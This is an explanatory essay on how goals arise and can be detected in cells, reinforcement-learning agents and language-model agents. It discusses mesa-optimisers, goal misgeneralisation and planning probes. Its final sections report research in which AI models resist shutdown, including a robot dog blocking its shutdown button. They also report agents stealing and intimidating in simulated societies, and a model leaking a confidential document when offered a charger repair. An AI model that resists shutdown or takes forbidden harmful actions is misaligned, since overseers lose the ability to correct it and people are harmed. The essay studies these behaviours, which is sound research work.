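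Some real bacteria behave like this. If researchers stop *Azospirillum brasilense* from metabolising an attractant, it loses its attraction to that chemical but not to others. Even *E. coli* may respond to its metabolism more than Julius Adler's experiments suggested. He found that it ignored glycerol, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues later found that it moved towards glycerol at similar concentrations. In Egbert's (2013) simulations in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cells that responded only to their metabolism could not prolong their survival in some situations, and cells that responded only to their surroundings could not do so in others. A simple switch was enough to combine the two strategies.

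The model shows that a need can guide behaviour without a stored goal or even a sensor. It offers much less support for the idea that this depends on self-production. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that the cells would find food in much the same way even if the catalyst did not speed up its own production. They also gave each cell a membrane from the start, whereas a living cell has to make one.

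### Reward as a return to balance

The other approach is to write the need down as a formula. Reinforcement learning normally takes rewards as given, so it doesn't explain why a meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of the body. They first define *drive* as the distance between the body's state and its set points:

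drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of one variable, such as blood sugar, and h₁* is its set point. The next term does the same for a second variable, such as body water, and so on. The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

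In the simplest case, with one variable and both n and m equal to 1, drive is the gap between the variable's level and its set point. Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 20 units. At level 60, the meal cuts the gap from 40 to 20, so it is worth +20. At level 100, it creates a gap of 20, so it is worth −20. At level 90, it moves the animal from 10 below the set point to 10 above, so it is worth 0.

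In this version, the meal is worth the same at 60 and at 80, although the animal is hungrier at 60. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the gap, and the meal is worth 1,200 at level 60 but only 400 at level 80. If the animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the meal's worth falls from 1,200 to about 610. This agrees with evidence of competition between needs, such as hunger reducing sexual behaviour.

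Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, provided that the agent gives more weight to the near future. Without that condition, an agent gains nothing by avoiding a crisis. In the simplest version, an agent with a set point of 100 earns 40 by going straight from 60 to 100. If it falls to 10 first, it loses 50 and then earns 90 by climbing back to 100, so the total is again 40. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the detour earns only −50 + 81 = 31.

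An agent that learns from such rewards can act before anything is wrong, which a thermostat can't do. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were injected with alcohol every day after a signal. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days they learned to warm themselves at the signal, and the drop disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol, they became too warm. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point over the whole day.

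Other simulated agents began 30 units from the set point, with no information about which direction was better, and moved one unit at a time. Over a million moves, one agent never went more than 40 units away. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals might learn in this way to avoid deadly states without ever visiting them. But the agent's level is only a number in a program that would run just as well if the number were 1,000.

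The reward also has to come quickly enough to learn from, and digestion is slow. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin therefore estimate a meal's effect on the body from its taste, and calculate the reward from that estimate. The agent is meant to keep its body stable, but it learns to pursue whatever tastes as if it would help. For example, it will work for saccharin, which tastes like sugar but has no calories and so does nothing for its needs.

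Di Paolo put the regulation inside the robot's controller instead. In his simulation from 2000, robots evolved to approach lights, and a neuron's connections changed whenever its activity left a certain range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first turned away from the light. The swap also pushed their neurons' activity out of range, so the connections kept changing until many of the robots approached lights again, although evolution had never selected them for coping with swapped sensors. The weakness is that evolution had tied stable activity to approaching lights but could equally have tied it to avoiding them, and the lights did nothing to keep the robots in existence.

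### Preferred observations instead of rewards

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does without rewards. The agent has a probability for each observation it might make, and high probabilities go to the observations that are normal for an agent of its kind. It then tries to avoid *surprise*, which has a technical meaning here:

surprise = −ln(probability of the observation)

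The agent can revise its beliefs to fit what it observes, or it can act so that its observations fit its preferences. Suppose a robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a charged battery and 0.1 to a low one. A charged battery then has a surprise of 0.11, and a low one has a surprise of 2.30. Driving to the charger gives an 80% chance of observing a charged battery, so the expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 0.55. Staying put gives a 50% chance and an expected surprise of 1.20, so the robot drives to the charger.

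A robot that received a reward of −0.11 for a charged battery and −2.30 for a low one would make the same choice. Keramati and Gutkin show that their own theory can be translated just as easily. If the preferred probability of each bodily state falls exponentially as drive rises, surprise equals drive plus a constant. They call reward redundant in Friston's theory, but the probabilities now contain the information that reward would have carried. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) likewise writes active inference as a loss to minimise and looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour.

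Active inference therefore rewrites the goal function more than it removes it. Swapping the robot's two probabilities would make it avoid the charger, so by the intervention test the probabilities are a represented goal. Fuller versions of the theory also count how much the agent would learn from an action, which gives it a reason to explore. Critics have long asked why an agent that avoids surprise would not sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that the agent prefers not to be hungry and would soon become hungry there. That answer relies on the agent's preferences, and an engineer could write preferences for paperclips in the same form.

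### Whether a need is just another objective

Some biologists doubt that bodies have set points. An animal's weight, for example, might simply settle where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that an energy function can describe such a system, and that this function is lowest where the system settles and is equivalent to drive. If they are right, such a function could also describe Egbert's cells, and a living thing's needs would no longer seem different in kind from a machine's objective.

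This objection shows that homeostatic learning does not do away with explicit objectives, but it does not show that Egbert's cells have them. Being able to write down a function for a system establishes only an ascribed goal. A marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point of an energy function, yet nobody thinks that the marble contains one. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent has an explicit goal because its program stores the set point and uses it to calculate rewards. If someone changes that number from 100 to 50, the agent will learn to eat less.

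Enactivists can reply that what matters is whether an agent must meet its needs to continue existing, not whether those needs are stored. A cell that starves loses the machinery it uses to find food. But a programmer can change the artificial agent's need by editing its set point. If the set point is zero, the agent will learn to starve itself, and its program will keep running.

This difference is real, but it concerns where a goal comes from and what happens to the agent if it fails, so it doesn't show that an imposed goal isn't a goal. Natural selection also shaped organisms from outside, and Jaeger accepts that it often produces their goal-directed behaviour. His case therefore has to rest on how organisms work now rather than on what shaped them. He also grants that a computer could simulate self-production, though he argues that the simulation would be incomplete and would not be alive.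 The claim that machines lack goals then depends on the claim that they aren't alive. Few people would dispute that, but we can infer little from it about how machines will behave.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, deny that life has any special status. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and hold that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could serve as well. In their view, intelligence consists of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. These require at most *grounding*, which ties an agent's symbols to something outside them that responds consistently to the agent's actions. They imagine a language model that runs on a server and has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It could sell code fixes and small programs online, compare what each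 earned, and do more of whatever paid best, with a person handling the bank transfers.

This is a good argument against the need for a body, but it only partly contradicts Jaeger. He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, while Ma and Narayanan explicitly leave it out. They could agree that the model on the server competently pursues a target that a person chose, but they would still disagree about Jaeger's further claim that algorithms will never surpass people in general intelligence. The progress of AI since 2023 counts against that claim.

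### Could vulnerable machines care for others?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, want engineers to give machines the stakes they lack. Their agents would be vulnerable, meaning that their surroundings could damage their sensors, limbs or decision-making. They would also be mortal, meaning that some states would permanently end their ability to act. Most simulated agents instead restart after a failure.

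Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such an agent to seek *empowerment*, roughly the amount of influence its actions have over what happens later, which falls to zero if it dies. To keep its options open, it should be wary of actions it can't undo, and prefer taking the lid off a jar to smashing it. Other agents can also widen or narrow its options. If it depends on them for a long time, it benefits from helping them stay capable, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being switched off.

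Some evidence is encouraging. In one set of simulations, agents had no reward for food or survival and only sought to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. They went straight to food when their energy was low and roamed when it wasn't, since death would have ended all variety. When the states of a simulated pet also counted towards this variety, an agent gave up some of its own freedom to move so that the pet could move more.

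The experiment closest to their proposal had less encouraging results. Two agents each had to keep their own body in balance to survive. Seeing a partner's condition was not enough to make an agent help. Agents helped only when the researchers made the partner's deviation from balance part of the agent's own drive.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula values an action by how much it reduces the agent's drive. Suppose drive is the square of the gap between the agent's level and a target of 100. The agent is at 80, its partner is at 60, and there is one 20-unit meal. Eating the meal is worth 400 to the agent and giving it away is worth nothing, so it eats. If its drive also includes the partner's squared gap, weighted equally, giving the meal away is worth 1,200, so it shares. The agent is just as vulnerable and hungry in both cases, and its choice changes only because the designer added a term to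 the objective.

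## What reward training leaves inside a neural network

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent calculates its own rewards from a set point stored in its program. When engineers train a neural network, a separate program usually calculates the reward, and a training algorithm uses it to adjust the network's connections. To find out what the trained network pursues, if anything, one has to look at the network as well as the reward.

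### How a reward changes a policy

A network's policy gives each available action a probability. In one of the simplest training methods, the network acts, a reward follows, and the algorithm adjusts the connections:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ ln π(a | s)

- θ stands for the strengths of the connections.
- π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more probable.
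- R is the reward, b is the reward that the algorithm expected, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network with a single adjustable number is equally likely to go left or right. It goes right and receives a reward of 1 when the expected reward was 0.5. If α is 1, the probability of going right in that situation rises from 0.50 to 0.56. A reward of 0 would have lowered it to 0.44.

In this formula, the reward is only a number that scales an adjustment. The network need not receive it as an input, and after training the engineers can delete the program that calculates it without changing what the network does. Alex Turner argued from this in 2022 that we should not assume a trained network has reward as its goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations may concern rubbish, bins or the colour of the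 bin lid, but none has to concern reward.

One reply is that some designs do put reward inside the agent. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones. Another is that a capable network might work out how its trainers score it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that if the scorers make mistakes, a network that aims at the score will score higher than one that aims at the task, so training will favour the first. Turner claimed only that this doesn't follow from the use of reward, and the formula supports that claim. He did not deny that it could happen, and Cotra's argument gives a reason to expect it in systems that understand their own training, which the small networks below do not.

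Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already separated the two objectives in 2019. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimiser, although its designers were. A trained network might also work without searching, or it might be a mesa-optimiser, a learned optimiser with its own objective. No agent of this latter kind was known when they wrote.

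### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early evidence came from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles as well as before. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

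In the training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so R − b was the same for both and the adjustments could not favour the coin. The evolved robot had the same problem with its lamp and charger, and the remedy was similar. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the network much more likely to collect it.

The CoinRun network may only have had a strong habit of moving right, so the result does not show that it represented the end of the level as a goal. Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network trained in a similar way, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. Eleven of its channels, which are internal grids of numbers laid out like the maze, tracked where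 the cheese was. By changing the values in these channels, the researchers could often draw the agent towards a spot with no cheese. That meets the standard for a represented goal, though their control was only partial. The network apparently had at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, neither of which was reward.

### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free method to train a network that played it very well. The network has no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. Its three layers run three times before each move and carry activity over to the next. Giving it extra time to compute, by showing it the opening position ten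 times before it moved, raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

Extra thinking time might help for reasons unrelated to planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a feature from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. It did far better than a similar probe that saw only the board. The predicted pushes joined up into routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some routes changed course when the first path was blocked. When the agent had to stand still for five moves, the plans decoded from its activity became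 more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then intervened in levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Steering the agent's own path this way made it solve the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Steering the path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Patterns from untrained probes worked in about a third of attempts or fewer.

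Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Particular channels stand for particular directions, and high activity at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time from both ends. Walls add negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it. Where two routes compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Toto, the robot from Brooks's laboratory, found its way by a similar spread of signals from the destination, but a programmer had designed that process.

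When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what 59 of these route-carrying channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped 37 other channels. They also used their understanding of the mechanism to improve it. The network had trained only on boards ten squares wide, but it solved a level forty squares wide after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

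Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its search fits Hubinger's definition well, but its objective is harder to identify. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, so an agent whose goal was the reward should value long routes less. However, the activity in the route channels does not reflect length. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes is thus a by-product of how it searches, much as the heaps of cubes were a by-product of where the robots' sensors pointed. The network also marks the targets, and activity spreading from them works as a rough score for each push. It seems fair to call that a represented goal, although it is much simpler than a utility function.

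"Model-free" therefore describes how engineers trained a network, not what it learned. This network plans, whereas the model-free learners that psychologists use to explain habits in rats store one value per action and cannot plan. It is unclear how common such planning is, because this network's layout mirrors the board square by square, which makes routes easy to represent. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a differently built Sokoban network and in a network playing a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

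### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues asked similar questions about GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. They drew square grids in text, 7 to 15 cells wide and ranging from open floor to mazes. They prompted the model to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid except in trials where fog hid part of it. In those trials, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and towards dead ends it had already seen, and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also headed for known dead ends.

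A standard search algorithm supplied the optimal moves for comparison. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only two thirds were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a bias towards one direction.

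Keys affected the model's behaviour even when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, training had left a tendency to seek keys that the prompt did not fully override.

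They then trained probes to predict what was in each cell from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The better probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time. It nearly always labelled the true goal cell as the goal, but often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its single best guess for the goal's location was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. They trained another probe to predict the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It got the first five moves all correct in at most 7.3% of cases, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

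Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes fit the map of the grid it seemed to be using. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe had decoded. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open floor, so many mistakes will be right on a wrong map by chance. Depending on the grid's size, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one, probably because the probe had misread the model.

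A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activity at one layer with its activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity at every layer at once always changed the move, but doing so at the cells of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. In the Sokoban experiments, altering one layer sent the agent down a chosen route. No comparable intervention has yet worked on GPT-OSS-20B, so the study shows that the model's activity carries information about the goal, but not which part of the model uses that information to choose moves.

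### When an agent must contain a world model

All these results concern particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something about every agent that is good at enough tasks, however its makers built or trained it. Their agent receives a goal as an input and outputs actions. A goal may be a chain of up to n steps, and it may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or else finding an engineer. The theorem assumes the following:

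- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities that govern what follows an action never change.
- The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

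Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a robot's grip holds 70% of the time. An experimenter tells it to grip ten times and lets it choose, by its first move, between two targets: at most six successes, or more than six. A competent robot chooses more than six. Offered at most seven or more than seven, it chooses at most seven. The switch shows that the grip holds about seven times in ten, although nobody asked the robot for a probability. If P is the true probability of some result, the estimate satisfies:

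error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a result has a probability of one half and a perfect agent can handle 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one must handle 101 steps for the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The recovered model was accurate on average, even though these agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the last assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

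Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. It is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build a general-purpose agent that never learns how the world works, but it applies much less to the robots Brooks built. Herbert could only collect cans, and nobody could give it a new goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect at goals one step ahead need not contain a model of the world, and Allen's lower layers worked at about that range.

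The theorem also uses "contain a model" in a weak sense. The model can be recovered from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would qualify. Still, the result is stronger than the good regulator theorems, which apply even to a doorstop, because the model has to predict what the environment will actually do. The theorem cannot settle whether goals must be explicit, because it assumes that the agent is given them.

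### Scoring a mouse

If goals are hard to find inside a network, one might measure goal-directedness from its behaviour instead. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time.

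For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. They pick the level that predicts the mouse best, which here is a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for blind guessing:

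(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, as does one that cannot affect whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

The 80% mouse might be half-hearted, or it might have a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

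goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, random wandering averages 0 and the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time averages 0.6. That mouse scores 1 if its nose is right only 80% of the time, because 0.6 is then the best it can do, but it scores 0.6 if its nose is perfect, because it could have averaged 1.

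In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured blocks as a separate task, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as accurately while building. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. This comparison depends on testing every ability the task needs, because a model that lacks an untested one will appear to be underusing the abilities it has.

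### Whether the score depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that any such score is objective, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is then as good as any other, and wandering looks the same as searching. The mouse scores 0, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the goal is absent. An experimenter could test for the goal by putting cheese in the maze.

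The problem is harder when two mice compete for the cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and its best move depends on what the other mouse will do. The simple calculation leaves this out, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods which include it quickly become too slow to run. This is a serious limit for AI systems that deal with people and with each other.

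They also doubt that probes will do better. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned, and they infer that goals are not directly encoded. But two networks can do the same job with different weights, so this shows only that one method failed. In the maze and Sokoban networks, by contrast, researchers read a single network's activity while it ran, and then changed its behaviour.

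In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on an observer's choices. They say an agent needs a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to its inputs. An observer has to decide what counts as each of these, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice as arbitrary. The mouse with the poor nose supports their claim about the boundary. If an observer counts the nose as part of the mouse, the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. The same behaviour scores 0.69 if the observer counts the nose as part of the surroundings, because the decision-maker that remains follows the smell every time.

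The choice of goal matters in the same way. If the cheese is always yellow, "cheese" and "something yellow" score equally well, as the coin and the end of the level would have in CoinRun's training levels. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score depends on which variables one measures and in which situations. They suggest that changing the situations could separate true goals from spurious ones. An experimenter can put a yellow sponge on one side and white cheese on the other, and even observers who disagreed about the score will see the mouse go to the same side.

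Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, which an observer could describe as having that goal. But turning the dial to 22 changes a working thermostat's behaviour and not the broken one's, however the observer describes them.

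## Language models acting in software and robots

A language-model agent's written instruction is an explicit goal, because changing it changes what the agent tries to do, as with robots that take orders in ordinary language. But the instruction is seldom the only influence on what the agent pursues, and in several recent experiments other influences overrode it.

On its own, a language model only turns text and images into more text. Engineers make it an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the updated text and writes its next command. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the task, so it can retain new information only in that text or in notes it saves.

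### Where the agent's goals come from

The written task usually has two parts, a user's request and a *system prompt*, the developer's standing description of the agent's job. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a small robot and a system prompt that made them office managers. The instructions in the prompt were to put the robot in the best possible position to help later when it had nothing left to do. This gives the agent something to pursue even when nobody has asked for anything.

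Models also acquire habits from training, in which developers first teach them to predict text and then reward them for solving problems. The model that fetched useless keys in Arghal's grid world probably had such a habit. Petr Lebedev of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told ScienceAlert that reward teaches models to get around obstacles to a solution, and that they treat a person announcing a shutdown as another obstacle. This is plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to vary the training while keeping everything else the same.

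Developers also train models to present a particular character, typically a helpful assistant that avoids hurting people. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes an experiment in which the startup Emergence AI let different models run small simulated societies. The instructions forbade theft and violence, but the agents had the tools for both. Agents running on xAI's model Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude committed none and spent their time drafting constitutions.

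The last source is the agent's surroundings. The security company Malwarebytes reports that when Emergence AI put Claude agents among agents that ran on other companies' models, the Claude agents took up intimidation and theft. Their training had not changed. They may have copied the other agents, or found that drafting constitutions worked badly when other agents stole. An observer who had seen the Claude agents only on their own would have overestimated their commitment to peace.

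### Borrowed bodies

A language-model agent is situated, because it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. It has no body of its own, even when it controls a robot. The model runs on computers that may be hundreds of kilometres away, receives pictures from the robot's camera and sends back commands. It could be answering email at the same time. If the robot's battery dies, the model keeps running.

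One model can use many bodies. Anthropic found that a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. The model has to work out from text and pictures what an animal learns over years from having a body. Sharrock and colleagues found that models drove their wheeled robot towards the stairs until the prompt specified that it had wheels. Even then, one model approached the stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the distance and drove off the edge. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and refused to deliver butter because it had no arms, although according to the prompt people would put things on its tray.

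In these tests, the robot's own software built a map, avoided obstacles and drove to whatever coordinates the model chose. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test the model's judgement separately from its motor control, so they used a robot vacuum's base with a camera and a laser scanner. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks that led up to or made up the job of passing someone the butter. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its trials, while people who steered the same robot through a web page completed 95%. In one task, the robot was supposed to notice that the user had left his desk and ask where he was, but no model ever did. In another, it had to wait until the user had taken the butter, but xAI's Grok 4 set off for its dock six seconds after announcing that it had arrived.

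Newer models are much better at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports tests from November 2026 on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The scores are not comparable with Butter-Bench's, but these models now seem to have more trouble handling objects than finding their way.

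### The robot that could not dock

Butter-Bench is best known for an incident during its setup, when the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept receiving the same message telling it to redock. At first it reported that the battery was at 19% and that docking had timed out, and it suggested that somebody check the dock. By the twenty-first attempt it was producing mock error messages, followed by therapy notes for a robot with "docking anxiety" and then a musical about failing to dock. In one reply, it announced that the system had achieved consciousness and chosen chaos.

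In the excerpts that Sharrock and colleagues published, the model sounded desperate to recharge, but the only actions it mentioned were checking its status and trying to dock, which is what each message told it to do. The situation it described hardly changed. The second reply gives the battery's voltage as 14.11, and so do the replies more than twenty attempts later. A battery in use would normally lose some voltage, so the model may have been copying old figures instead of taking new readings.

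A simpler explanation is that each reply became part of the text the model read before writing the next one. Once a few replies were jokes about a robot stuck in a loop, more jokes were the most likely continuation. They drew on stories about malfunctioning computers, and one reply quotes the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The evolved robot that returned to its charger is better evidence of behaviour that depends on a battery, because its route changed when its charge was low and it did not use language. A fair test for Claude would leave the battery low and stop sending the message. If the model then looked for the charger, the low battery would be part of the cause.

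Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but it wrote nothing like a musical. They then tried to use the battery as leverage. They made the charger appear broken and offered to repair it in exchange for pictures of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without understanding what was on the screen. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to share the text but told the user exactly where the open laptop was. Without the same request on a full battery for comparison, we can't tell whether the low battery made any difference.

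### Why some models resist being switched off

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a more direct test of whether a model protects its ability to act. The researchers gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room that contained a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. The two results are consistent, since three cases in ten trials fit a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. When the researchers told the model to allow shutdown, the rate in simulation fell to 2 in 100.

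The model may have resisted shutdown because it had a goal of staying on, or only because the dog can't patrol once it is switched off. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguishes between these explanations using a related software test that Palisade had devised earlier. A model has to solve a series of maths problems and submit the answers at the end. Partway through, it is told that requesting the next problem will shut its machine down. DeepMind's researchers counted only an immediate request as compliance, so a model that first tried to submit its answers early was counted as non-compliant.

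By this strict standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 trials when it had no instructions about shutdown, and in 84% when the user's message included an advance instruction to allow it. In the remaining trials, the model's written reasoning referred to a need to finish the task or save its progress. The researchers then changed the message to specify that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should do so by requesting the next problem. Compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with these clearer instructions. In a small replication for a course run by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's.

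The most informative condition used the original, unclear instructions but announced the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This suggests that the earlier non-compliance was tied to the unfinished task, since a drive to survive would have persisted after the task was done. DeepMind's researchers also report that in a third of the cases where Gemini did not comply at once, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This rose to 89% of the cases where it had received an advance warning and still did not comply.

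Commenters on DeepMind's post disagree about what the result implies. One argued that instrumental convergence predicts it, because the agent avoids shutdown in order to achieve something else. On this view, the clearer prompt outweighed that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write such a prompt for every harmful shortcut. Someone replied that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is different from having acquired a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the test gives no evidence of the second. The reply is right about what the test found, but the first commenter is also right that a model needs no survival drive to reason this way, because any unfinished task can give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

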